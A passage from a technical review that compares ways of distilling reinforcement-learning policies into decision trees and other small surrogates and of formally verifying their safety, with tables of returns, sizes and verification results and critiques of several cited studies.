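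The same pruning study also distilled a half-cheetah policy, again with a limit of 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes. The tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898, a loss of 44 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for VIPER. If the two versions of the simulated robot are comparable, the newer tree scores higher than VIPER's with about a fifth of the nodes, and its loss is larger because the network it copies is much better.

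### One task, several methods

Researchers have tried several of these methods on a simulated lunar landing, so these methods can be compared more directly. The engines are either on or off in the first two rows of the table and have continuous thrust in the others.

| Model | Size | Return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree, depth up to 8 (Marton and colleagues) | 292 nodes* | −150 | 241 |
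| SYMPOL (Marton and colleagues) | 51 nodes* | −57 | 241 |
| Distilled tree before pruning | 2,047 nodes | 236 | 262 |
| The same tree after pruning | 63 nodes | 206 | 262 |
| Voronoi regions placed with the critic (Deproost and colleagues) | 56 regions, about 1,450 numbers | 155 | 162 |

\* Average over all of the study's tasks.

The pruned tree is about as small as SYMPOL's average tree but scores 263 points more. One possible reason is that the pruning algorithm starts with the nodes the policy visits least often and undoes any cut that lowers the return too far. This check matters because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. Another possible reason is that the extraction method the pruning study builds on can combine several variables in one test, as Marton and colleagues note, whereas SYMPOL's tests use one variable each.

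The score of 206 may also be partly luck. The same tree scored 164 with 126 leaves, 206 with 32 and 168 with 31. The standard deviation between episodes was 91 or more, so these differences may be mostly noise, and the best score among many pruned trees tends to overstate that tree's true performance.

SYMPOL does better on other tasks. It matches the network's perfect score of 500 on cart-pole and scores 94 on mountain car, compared with the network's 95. In a grid world with a gap in a wall of lava, it scores 0.953 and the network scores 0.760. A SYMPOL tree of depth seven could have 255 nodes, but the average after pruning is 50.5. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes the reduction to redundant paths that the method learns during training.

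Making a policy small is easy if performance doesn't matter. Marton and colleagues also converted soft decision trees into ordinary ones, which averaged only 16.5 nodes but scored 128 out of 500 on cart-pole.

### Losses that the average return hides

On the navigation task with a pit, from the first Voronoi study by Deproost and colleagues, the best distilled policy had 13 regions. Across 85,000 runs, the distilled policies had an average return of 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the network. Most of this loss was a safety problem in a minority of runs. About 13 per cent of the distilled policies' runs were outliers with an average return of −8.0, presumably because the agent fell into the pit, which carries a 10-point penalty. The other runs averaged about 15.8. The medians were much closer than the means, at 15.4 for the distilled policies and 17.0 for the network.

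A tree can also match the network's return exactly and still be a worse controller. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained a network with two layers of 256 units to balance a pole on a cart using continuous forces, then distilled it into a tree of depth seven. The network has 67,329 parameters. A tree of that depth has at most 127 tests and 128 leaves, so it can be described with at most 382 numbers. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the network did.

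But the tree can output only a limited number of forces, so it pushes the cart back and forth in rapid jerks, while the network makes small, smooth corrections. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could wear out real hardware. The reward is one point for every step the pole stays up, so the return doesn't reflect the jerks. It is unclear how far the pole swings. The paper reports about 0.5 radians to either side, but it also states that the episode ends at 0.209 radians, which would make that impossible.

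One suggestion is to smooth the tree's output with a filter. Another option is to put a linear formula in each leaf. Bastani and colleagues did this for a cart-pole controller with continuous forces, and a three-node tree achieved a perfect score.

The tree is shallow partly because it can test one engineered input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, instead of using many separate tests of angle and velocity.

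### Short rules, but many of them

Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, measure a policy's size by the length of its rules. A formula neural network first turns the state into yes-or-no conditions. Each unit in the next layer joins some of these conditions with "and" or with "or" to form a logical rule. The last layer scores each action by adding up the weights of the rules that are true, and the policy takes the available action with the highest score.

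The team trained formula networks to imitate ordinary networks on 26 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or driving a truck along a partly icy road. Average rule length depended mainly on the choice of conditions. Rules averaged 47 conditions when there was a separate condition for every possible value of every variable, such as "x = 3", but six when the conditions came from the task's own model, such as "y ≤ 5" or "x = y + 1".

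The formula networks with short rules reached the goal in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 83 per cent for the original networks. These formula networks had learned to copy only the action the original network chose. Formula networks that learned to copy the original network's estimated value for every action also had short rules, with eight conditions, but reached the goal in only 57 per cent of runs.

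A rule of average length has six conditions and is easy to read, but each network has 128 to 512 rules, any of which can affect the score of any action. Even with 128 rules, a reader may have to check 768 conditions to learn why one action scored higher than another. In a decision tree of depth seven, the reader would have to check at most seven tests to explain the choice. Rule length matters more for verification than for readability, as shorter rules led to fewer timeouts.

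### What makes the models grow

The later Voronoi study by Deproost and colleagues covers tasks with 2 to 24 state variables. The last column shows how many numbers are needed to specify all the reference points and linear controllers.

| Task | State variables | Network's return | Distilled return | Regions | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a pit | 2 | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 29 |
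| Mountain car | 2 | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 29 |
| Lunar landing | 8 | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 1,453 |
| Two-legged walker | 24 | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 14,471 |

The walker's policy has 32 times as many regions as the pit task's, but it stores 500 times as much information because each region also needs longer formulas. Part of this growth comes from settings that Deproost and colleagues tuned by hand for each task. The algorithm could add up to ten regions in each of 100 rounds for the walker, but only up to three in each of ten rounds for the pit task. More regions don't necessarily improve performance. With random placement, the walker's policy had 364 regions but scored only 195.

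Trees can also grow with the density of hazards, even when the number of variables stays the same. Every frozen-lake grid has the same two coordinates, but Rieder and colleagues found that the trees stayed small on very large grids when holes covered about 4 per cent of the tiles and grew when they covered 20 per cent. Where holes lie close together, dangerous and critical tiles alternate over short distances, so the tree needs more tests to separate them.

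On the highway, letting the car change speed enlarges the single tree more than adding a lane does. A third lane increases the tree from 7 to 18 nodes at fixed speed, while variable speed increases it from 7 to 113 nodes with two lanes and from 18 to 555 with three. Whether the car can brake in time depends on both distance and speed, and tests on a single variable capture that combination poorly. Engineered tests help, but the tree reached 555 nodes even with several of them available.

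For the team of drones, trees that could use 50 engineered features chose the same action as the network 97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78.2 per cent for trees that used the 14 raw observations. The trees were not small even with the engineered features, and the drones move on a grid of only 20 by 20 cells.

Legged robots are the clearest case for which there is no small surrogate. With the same limit of 1,024 leaves, the pruning study's tree for a simulated swimming robot matched its network's score of 355 points, but its tree for a two-legged walker scored 1,815 points against the network's 3,917. The walker tree's return also varied much more between episodes than the network's, probably because the robot sometimes fell. A walking robot's feet repeatedly touch and leave the ground, and the right forces change abruptly each time, which may be why 1,024 leaves aren't enough. Dey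 and colleagues' group of small networks lost only 5 per cent on the half-cheetah, but that surrogate is still made of networks.

VIPER's decision tree for Pong used the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, which a separate program had to extract from the screen. A robot that steers by camera would need an equally reliable program before a small tree could replace its policy, and that program may well be another neural network.

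## How is a simplified policy proved safe?

A decision tree is easier to verify than a network because it divides the state space into regions, one per leaf, and applies one fixed action or formula in each. A verifier can therefore follow whole sets of states through the closed loop. At each step, it splits the current set along the borders between regions, applies each region's action or formula to the piece inside it, and collects the results.

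### Following a set of states

Suppose a robot moves along a rail and is safe as long as its position x is between 0 and 1. It starts anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Its tree has one test. If x is at most 0.5, the robot moves right by 0.3, and otherwise it moves left by 0.3.

| | Piece where x ≤ 0.5 | Piece where x > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| After one step | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
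| After two steps | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

In the first step, the left piece moves to the stretch from 0.7 to 0.8, and the right piece moves to the stretch from 0.2 to 0.5. In the second step, each piece returns to where it started, so all later steps repeat these two. Calculating two steps is therefore enough to show that the robot never leaves the stretch from 0.2 to 0.8 and is safe forever.

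In most systems the set never returns exactly to its starting point, but the proof also works if the new set lies inside the states already covered. If that never happens, the proof holds only up to the verification horizon.

The main difficulty is the number of pieces. If every piece crossed one border at every step, there would be more than a billion pieces after 30 steps. In practice most pieces stay within one leaf for a while, and the verifier can drop any piece that lies inside another. It can also merge neighbouring pieces into a larger one, but this loses precision. On the rail, merging the two pieces after the first step gives the stretch from 0.2 to 0.8, which includes positions between 0.5 and 0.7 that the robot can't occupy at that moment.

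### Boxes and zonotopes

With several state variables, the simplest piece is a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each variable. A leaf of an ordinary tree is also a box, so cutting a box along the leaves is exact. The dynamics cause the loss of precision, through the wrapping effect. If a car's position and velocity both lie between 0 and 1, and each step adds the velocity to the position, the square of possible states becomes a slanted parallelogram, and the smallest box around it has twice its area.

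A zonotope can represent the parallelogram exactly. It consists of a centre c and a list of directions g₁ to gₘ, and contains all points

c + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ, with each a between −1 and 1

Linear dynamics change only a zonotope's centre and directions, so this step loses no precision. Cutting a slanted zonotope along a leaf's border does lose precision, because the resulting piece is usually no longer a zonotope and the verifier has to enclose it in a larger one. Whether boxes or zonotopes work better therefore depends on the task. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes for cart-pole, where the tree often switches its action and the verifier has to cut often, and zonotopes for mountain car, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other.

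A safety check that covers only the moments when the robot makes a decision can miss a violation between them. A robot that moves at one metre per second and decides once a second may be in front of a thin post at one decision and past it at the next, so the check would miss the collision. According to König and colleagues, Schilling and colleagues (2023) follow sets of states through tree policies in continuous time. The computed set must then contain every state between one decision and the next.

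### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A verifier can also write the question as one logical formula and give it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The state is five numbers: the ball's position and velocity in two directions, and the position of the paddle at the bottom. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball rises or falls by at least one unit per step. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played for the maximum 250 steps in all 50 test games.

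The paddle must never miss, however long the game lasts, so the team reduced this requirement to one that covers a fixed number of steps. If the ball is falling in the upper half, it must rise again within the next 40 steps. Only the paddle can make a falling ball rise. After rising, the ball bounces off the top and falls through the upper half again, so the same argument applies to every later round.

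The formula contains a copy of the state for each step, s₀ to s₄₀, and describes a lost game with three kinds of constraint:

- In s₀, the ball is in the upper half and falling.
- Each state follows from the one before it. For every region in which the tree and the ball obey a fixed linear rule, if sₜ₋₁ is in that region, then sₜ is the result of that rule.
- The ball is not rising in any of the states s₁ to s₄₀.

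If the solver proves that no values satisfy all the constraints, the tree never loses. If it finds such values, they are a complete record of a lost game. For the 31-node tree, the solver found a lost game in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it.

Bastani and colleagues repaired this in two ways. The first was to find a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action and add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. The second was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. The solver proved that either repair is enough, and each check took just under five seconds. The first repair relies on the tree's structure, since a network has no single weight that controls one region of states. The second could be better on a real robot if a slightly wider gripper is easy to fit.

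The proof for cart-pole was much weaker. The solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for ten steps if all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. At the usual 0.02 seconds per step, ten steps last a fifth of a second. The proof also relies on a linear approximation of the dynamics, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

Such formulas, including the Turtlebot's twelve-step queries, grow with the horizon. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a compromise in which the solver handles only a few steps at a time, and the reachable set at the end of one stretch becomes the start set for the next. This keeps each formula small, but errors accumulate across stretches, as they would not with a single large formula.

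### Proofs without a time limit

Control engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that behaves like the energy of a swing with friction. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the robot moves toward the goal. For example, if a robot's position x changes at the rate −2x and its goal is x = 0, the function V = x² works. Its rate of change is 2x × (−2x) = −4x², which is negative everywhere except at the goal, so the robot approaches the goal from any starting position. The proof needs no simulation and is not limited to a fixed period of time.

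Bastani and colleagues applied this to a three-node cart-pole tree with a linear formula in each leaf. Near the balanced state, the tree uses only the leaf that contains that state, so it acts there as a linear controller. An optimiser first found a V made up of squares and products of the four state variables, using a linear approximation of the dynamics. It then used a more accurate polynomial approximation to compute the largest ρ for which V decreases wherever V ≤ ρ. This took 3.9 seconds, and the resulting region contains all states within 0.03 of balance in every variable. An algorithm that checks the state space piece by piece ran for more than ten minutes and covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of that region's volume.

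The argument has a gap at the leaf's border. Bastani and colleagues count as safe every state in the leaf where V is at most ρ, but a path from such a state can cross the border on its way to the goal, and another leaf's formula then takes over. The proof does hold for a smaller region where V is at most some value below ρ, chosen so that the region lies entirely inside the leaf. Since V keeps decreasing, no path can leave this region.

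The experiment also showed that a perfect return doesn't imply stability. An earlier tree and the network it copied both earned all 200 points without being stable, because the reward only requires that the pole not fall. To get a stable tree, the team had to distill it from a different teacher, a controller computed from the equations of motion.

Predicate abstraction is another way to avoid a time limit. It groups states by which of a few chosen conditions they satisfy. On the rail, the condition "x ≤ 0.5" divides the safe stretch into a left and a right group. The robot moves from the left group (0 to 0.5) to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and from the right group to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. Both ranges lie inside the safe stretch, so the robot stays safe forever from any safe start, not just from starts between 0.4 and 0.8.

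With k conditions there are at most 2ᵏ groups, so the search always ends. But one group counts as leading to another if even one of its states does, so the abstraction can contain paths to a violation that no real run follows. When this happens, the verifier adds a condition that splits the group and tries again.

This method can also handle tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. The action depends on one leaf from every tree, so ten trees with eight leaves each allow about a billion combinations, although many of these include leaves whose conditions contradict one another. According to König and colleagues, Jain and colleagues (2024) combine predicate abstraction with Veritas, a solver built for trees, to compute which states the system can reach over unlimited time.

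### Retraining a tree on its counterexamples

A failed proof doesn't produce a safe policy, and training new trees until one happens to pass is slow. König and colleagues instead use the counterexamples to retrain the tree that failed. Their method, VESPA (Verifiable Symbolic Policy Adaptation), repeats four steps:

1. Follow the set of all start states until a piece violates the requirement or the horizon ends.
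2. Take the part of the piece that violates the requirement and undo its recorded actions, one by one, to find where it came from.
3. Continue training the tree by reinforcement learning. Half of the episodes start in the regions found in step 2 and the other half at ordinary start states.
4. Verify the new tree and discard it if the result is worse than before.

Step 2 is necessary because training from a state where the pole has already fallen would be useless. Suppose the robot on the rail moved right by 0.6 instead of 0.3. The piece from 0.4 to 0.5 would then land between 1.0 and 1.1, outside the safe stretch. Undoing the move returns the robot to positions between 0.4 and 0.5, where a different action could still help. For cart-pole, VESPA goes back ten steps. For mountain car, it goes back to the start, because a failure to reach the hilltop shows up only at the end and often depends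 on the first few moves.

The experiments began with SYMPOL trees of depth seven that had failed verification. On cart-pole, the pole had to stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 200 steps. On mountain car, the car had to reach the goal within 200 steps from every start position, and the verifier divided the range of positions into 16,384 slices. As a control, König and colleagues ran the same loop but started all training episodes at ordinary start states.

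| | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean verified steps before | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Cart-pole: mean verified steps after | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: runs that ended at the memory limit | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Cart-pole: mean return, before and after | 496 and 423 | 496 and 477 |
| Mountain car: runs with a full proof | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: mean return, before and after | 84 and 92 | 84 and 92 |

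On mountain car, these proofs cover every allowed start position. Earlier proofs for this task, including one by Schilling and colleagues, covered 15 to 30 per cent of these positions. Before retraining, the verifier could prove success for 55.7 per cent of the slices on average, and no tree passed completely.

The verifier did not prove any cart-pole tree safe for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs, it ran out of memory for the pieces, so these trees may be safe for longer than it could prove. On average, it proved safety for 92.7 steps, which is about nine times the horizon of Bastani and colleagues' proof but less than two seconds of balancing.

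The return probably fell from 496 to 423 because retraining episodes stop after 200 steps, while the return is counted over 500. A tree can therefore learn to let the cart drift, as long as the cart reaches the edge after step 200. The median return was still 492, so a minority of runs caused most of the loss.

The control experiment shows that counterexamples mainly make the improvement faster. On cart-pole, VESPA reached an average of 85 steps after two rounds, while the control, which used no counterexamples, needed ten rounds. VESPA gained 29 steps in total and the control gained 21, so much of the benefit seems to come from further training combined with a verifier that rejects worse trees. The true difference may be larger, because more of VESPA's runs stopped early at the memory limit.

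Some counterexamples might not be real, because the computed sets are over-approximations. This rarely happened on mountain car, where König and colleagues simulated runs from 2,737 slices that had no proof and found a real failure in 98.6 per cent of them. Over-approximation had more effect on cart-pole. In 21 cases, they divided the part of the start set that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of the 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the original proof had failed. The number of verified steps therefore depends on the verifier's precision as well as on the tree.

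### Failures that a high return hid

König and colleagues found that the return is a poor guide to safety even in cart-pole, where the policy stops earning points as soon as it violates the requirement. They tried to verify three VIPER trees and three SYMPOL trees, each with a return of at least 490 out of 500. None passed for 200 steps, and the proof for one covered only 27 steps. All six would have passed the ten-step check from 2018.

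They found that a VIPER tree of depth ten failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million random start states. Each failure lowers an episode's return by at most 500 points, so the failures lower the average return by at most 0.00006 points. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure. For a 95 per cent chance, it would need about 25 million episodes.

Such a small share of the start states can still form a noticeable region. Cart-pole has four state variables, and a box that spans 1.9 per cent of each one's start range makes up 12 hundred-millionths of the total volume. With more variables, the same share would be an even wider box.

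Whether one failure in eight million starts is acceptable depends on how people use the robot. If a thousand robots each restarted once a minute from random states, there would be about one failure every six days across the group. A robot that always starts from the same docking station might never fail, or it might fail every time if the station puts it in the bad region.

### Can a verifier handle the network directly?

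Safety is a reason to replace a network with a tree only while verifiers cannot prove the same things about the network itself, and in 2018 they were far from doing so. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs of a Pong policy can change before its action changes. For a tree, this only requires finding the nearest point in any leaf with a different action. This took under 2.9 seconds per state for their 769-node tree, and 36 to 40 seconds for the roughly ten times larger tree that DAgger produced. Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. It also computed the distance only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The tree had not been copied from the network in this test, so the results compare the verification methods more than the two policies.

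Network verifiers have since become much faster. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It avoids trying all the on-off patterns. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1. Its output then lies between the lines αx and (x + 1)/2 for any α from 0 to 1. With two such lines for every undecided ReLU, the tool can compute linear bounds on the network's output in a quick pass on a graphics processor, and it adjusts the α values to tighten these bounds. If they are still too loose, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off, and processes many such cases at once. Building a competitive verifier may also be getting easier, as the second-place tool, vibecheck, took two months to build with an AI coding assistant,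 Claude Code.

The competition allows 116 seconds for each of 186 checks of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Single-step checks hardly require a tree for a network as small as the Turtlebot's. Marzari and colleagues find that tools based on such bounds scale better than exact solvers on several control tasks.

Large networks that process images can still be too hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 checks of image classifiers, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 checks (5 per cent), and on 14 per cent of the checks for one network, although the networks had been trained to be provably robust. Networks that steer robots by camera are similarly hard to verify, but a small tree couldn't replace them because it can't process camera images.

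Stability proofs are no longer limited to simple controllers. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to prove a network controller stable except by enumerating states. The 2026 competition includes 80 Lyapunov checks for the network controller of a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, with time limits averaging under half a minute. Another 12 checks test whether a learned safety certificate is valid in every state of a bounded region, for tasks with two to six state variables.

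Closed loops are harder to verify, and a separate competition covers them. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 tasks with network controllers in continuous time. CORA, one of the tools, found a proof in 14 of its 23 test cases and a violation in seven, and left two undecided. The table shows some of its results.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
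|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a car | 6 | 5 s | Proof | 3 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | Proof | 33 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violation | 7 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Proof | 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proof | 2 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | Proof for a smaller start set | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

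Small networks therefore don't always need a simpler surrogate, even for proofs over many steps. The quadrotor's controller has three layers of 64 units, and its task has 12 state variables, three times as many as VESPA's cart-pole task. But the horizons are short, and the team tuned CORA's settings for each task. In spacecraft docking, the simulated runs looked stable while the computed set grew out of control. In cart-pole, the proof works only if each variable's starting range is cut to 40 per cent of the original, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the starting volume.

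Even so, the cart-pole result counts against the claim that trees are easier to verify. CORA's proof for a network covers ten seconds, or about 500 decisions, while VESPA's trees averaged at least 93 verified decisions. The two tasks use different physical parameters, and CORA's reduced start set has only about a tenth of the volume of VESPA's, but the difference in how the controllers behave probably matters more. The network applies a finely graded force and brings the pole almost to rest, so the set of possible states shrinks over time. VESPA's trees can only push left or right at full strength, so the pole keeps wobbling. The borders between leaves then keep cutting the set into more pieces, which can make the closed loop harder to verify even though the policy is simpler.

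An alternative to distilling a tree from a network is to train a small network that a verifier can handle. The two navigation controllers are both networks with two layers of 64 units, but one of them learned from whole sets of possible states instead of single states, which made its proof about 180 times as fast.

Trees keep a clear advantage when an engineer wants to find every state in which a policy chooses a particular action. In a tree, these states are contained in the leaves with that action, and each leaf is a box with known limits. For a network in a vertical collision-avoidance task, Marzari and colleagues list a time of 6,352 seconds to calculate the unsafe region exactly. An approximate method found 90.8 per cent of the region in 12.8 seconds, but repairing only that part would leave the other 9.2 per cent unsafe.

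## Does a result about the simple model hold for the original policy?

A result about the simple model doesn't automatically hold for the original policy. If a tree chooses a different action from the network on 1 per cent of steps, independently each time, the two agree throughout a 100-step run with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. In the other 63 per cent of runs, they disagree at least once, and a proof about the tree doesn't cover what the network does after that. At the 97.9 per cent fidelity of the drone trees, 88 per cent of runs would include a disagreement. To keep that share below 5 per cent, a tree could differ from the network on only about one step in 2,000.

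Real disagreements are not independent, and many are harmless. But fidelity is an average over states, and a disagreement in a single state may be enough to cause a violation. In the example of the robot on a rail, the tree provably keeps the robot between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the tree was copied from a network that makes the same moves except between 0.750 and 0.756, where the network moves right instead of left. The two agree on 99 per cent of the stretch from 0.2 to 0.8. Yet the network moves the robot from 0.75 to 1.05, which is outside the safe range, and it makes a similar error from 3 per cent of the start positions.

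### From recorded runs to a graph

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, try to get a safety result for a network from a small graph of its behaviour. The graph comes from CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), which McCalmon, Le and colleagues introduced in *CAPS* (2022) to explain policies to people without technical training. Its forerunner is a method by Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, that summarises a policy as a Markov chain of abstract states. CAPS builds its graph in five steps:

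1. Record fewer than 500 steps of the policy, with the state, the action, the estimated value and the next state.
2. Group the recorded states with a clustering algorithm called CLTree. It scatters artificial points evenly over the state space and trains a decision tree to separate them from the real ones. The groups are the leaves where real points are dense.
3. Choose how far to cut the tree back. The score to minimise adds up the error in the estimated values, the uncertainty about the action within each group, and a penalty for every extra group.
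4. Draw arrows between groups. The probability of going from one group to another is the share of recorded steps in the first that ended in the second.
5. Label each group with phrases that a user has supplied, such as "near the start".

The arrows therefore show only the transitions that were recorded. A transition that happens once in a thousand steps has a 61 per cent chance of being missing from a record of 500 steps. If a group has 50 recorded visits and none led to a collision, the true probability of a collision could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar policy graph, also built from an agent's recorded interactions, that groups states by the logical conditions they satisfy.

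### Model checking, then a search

Le and colleagues add a learned estimate of risk, which here means the expected discounted safety cost if the policy carries on as usual. (Rieder and colleagues' risk assumed the safest possible behaviour instead.) A group counts as unsafe if its estimate exceeds a threshold. The model checker Storm then tests whether the policy reaches its goal without entering an unsafe group, with at least a required probability p:

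P≥p [¬unsafe U goal]

If the graph fails this test, Storm returns a path through the groups as a counterexample. If it passes, the framework begins a falsification search from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. It runs the policy from each one and uses five small networks to check whether the current state and action resemble the recorded data. If they do, the search alters the state, pushing it toward regions where the policy's value estimates fit badly. It flags a violation when the estimated risk of the current state and action exceeds a threshold.

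The experiments cover two simulated navigation tasks, Navigation2 and Maze, and a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. Storm found 5 to 11 violations in each task. Le and colleagues also ran the search, with a budget of 100 episodes, and repeated the two navigation tests with a shield. They compared CAPS with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that ignores the policy's actions.

| Task | Action fidelity with CAPS | Action fidelity with K-means | Violations flagged by the search | Flagged with the shield on |
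|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 83% | 60% | 86 | 57 |
| Maze | 51% | 36% | 94 | 63 |
| Insulin dosing | 37% | 25% | under 100 | not tested |

The counts of 94 and 86 are violations flagged by the search, not collisions. The search flags a violation when a learned estimate crosses a threshold, sometimes in a state that the search has altered and that the policy might never reach. Each run stops at its first flag, so 100 episodes can produce at most 100 flags, and the runs start from the states that already looked most dangerous. The counts therefore don't measure how often the policy fails in normal use.

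The same problem affects the claim that the search finds unusually novel failures. In insulin dosing, the flagged cases were at an average distance of just over 49 from the recorded data when the search altered states once, and 534 when it altered them up to 20 times. A competing search method, DRLFuzz, flagged 100 cases at a distance of 5.8. More alteration moves a state farther from the data, where a learned risk estimate is least reliable.

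### What the fidelity figures measure

Le and colleagues report fidelity as the share of groups in which the graph preserves the policy's action. McCalmon and colleagues had instead run the policy for about 2,000 steps and counted how often its action matched the graph's. Fidelity on Navigation2 is lower by that stricter measure. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that an extended CAPS graph matched the same type of agent on 63.4 per cent of steps in this task. If mismatches were independent, the graph would predict ten actions in a row correctly about 1 per cent of the time.

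A low figure means the graph is a poor stand-in for the policy, but we can infer less from it about Storm's answer. Le and colleagues label the graph's arrows with transition probabilities calculated from transition counts in the policy's own runs. Storm's result depends more on these counts, and on whether the current group is enough to predict the next one, than on which action the graph displays.

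Le and colleagues attribute the poor results with K-means to low fidelity. Its graphs yielded two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. Their figures only partly support this explanation. With CAPS, Storm found at least five violations in insulin dosing at a fidelity of 37 per cent, while K-means gave only two in Navigation2 at 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Finding more violations also doesn't show that a graph is better unless the violations are real.

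### Paths that no robot follows

Merging states can create such false violations. Suppose one group contains every state inside a corridor. In 90 recorded runs, the robot enters slowly from a side room and always stops before the far wall. In ten other runs, it enters fast from a hall and always hits the wall. The graph gives every robot in the corridor a 10 per cent chance of a collision. If the required probability of success is 0.95, Storm wrongly rejects the policy for robots from the side room. If the requirement is only 0.85, Storm accepts the policy even for robots from the hall, although they always crash.

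A counterexample is called spurious if no real run matches it. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) states that when the abstraction is an over-approximation, a proof of safety carries over to the original, but a counterexample has to be checked. If the counterexample is spurious, the abstraction needs finer groups.

Le and colleagues follow the opposite rule. If Storm finds a violation, they conclude "with certainty" that the policy is unsafe, and they treat a pass as inconclusive. This would be correct if every path in the graph were a real run. But the graph joins recorded transitions into paths that no single run followed, like the one from the side room to the wall. It also lacks any transitions that weren't recorded, so neither a violation nor a pass is certain to hold for the policy.

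Earlier methods that learn a model from recorded runs check their counterexamples. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) tests each counterexample statistically, because merging states can inflate a path's probability, and splits groups of merged states at the transition that differs most from the data. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simulates counterexamples and stops when it can't reproduce an abstract transition with real states. Le and colleagues' method has no such step, although replaying 5 to 11 paths in a simulator would take little computation.

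The labels can be wrong too, because the risk estimate may mark a group as "unsafe" when it is not. For the unmodified agent in Navigation2, Shefin and colleagues measured a normalised error of 44.5 per cent between the graph's risk values and the agent's. Across five versions of the agent, the error ranged from 33.2 to 62.8 per cent. They claim an error below 33.5 per cent in their introduction, but only one of the five versions achieved this.

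### What the probabilistic guarantee assumes

Le and colleagues also offer a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which states that the chance of missing a violation is at most δ. It rests on three assumptions:

- The graph over-approximates the states the policy can reach, and every unsafe run either appears in it or begins in a group flagged as high-risk.
- The risk estimate is off by at most a fixed amount for every state and action.
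- The five networks assign high uncertainty to anything unlike the recorded data, with a failure probability of at most δ.

The first assumption is most of what a verifier would need to prove. A graph built by counting transitions in a limited record gives no reason to believe it, and the same paper lists missing transitions as one of the main problems with the approach. The second assumption requires accuracy in every state, including states unlike any in the training data.

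Even if all three hold, the argument has a gap, because high uncertainty about a region doesn't mean that the search will visit it. The search starts from recorded states and has a limited budget. Theorems of this kind normally specify how many samples are enough. This one includes neither the number of recorded steps nor the number of search episodes, so as stated its guarantee would be the same after one episode as after a million.

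In one experiment, a shield switches to another network when the estimated risk of the policy's action is too high. With the shield on, the formal check with Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still flagged 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Le and colleagues conclude that shielding can help a policy pass the formal check by mistake, so the search is needed as a second test.

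Other explanations are possible. With p = 0.95, an example value from the paper, even a perfect graph would pass a policy that fails in one run out of 20. The graph may also describe a shielded agent badly. When Shefin and colleagues patched their agent with the same kind of safety network, the share of matching actions fell from 63.4 to 34.3 per cent. Some of the remaining flags may also be false alarms. Because the shield and the search use the same risk estimate, we can't tell from the experiment whether the shield reduced actual collisions by a third or only the number of high estimates.

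### Running the verified model, or keeping it in reserve

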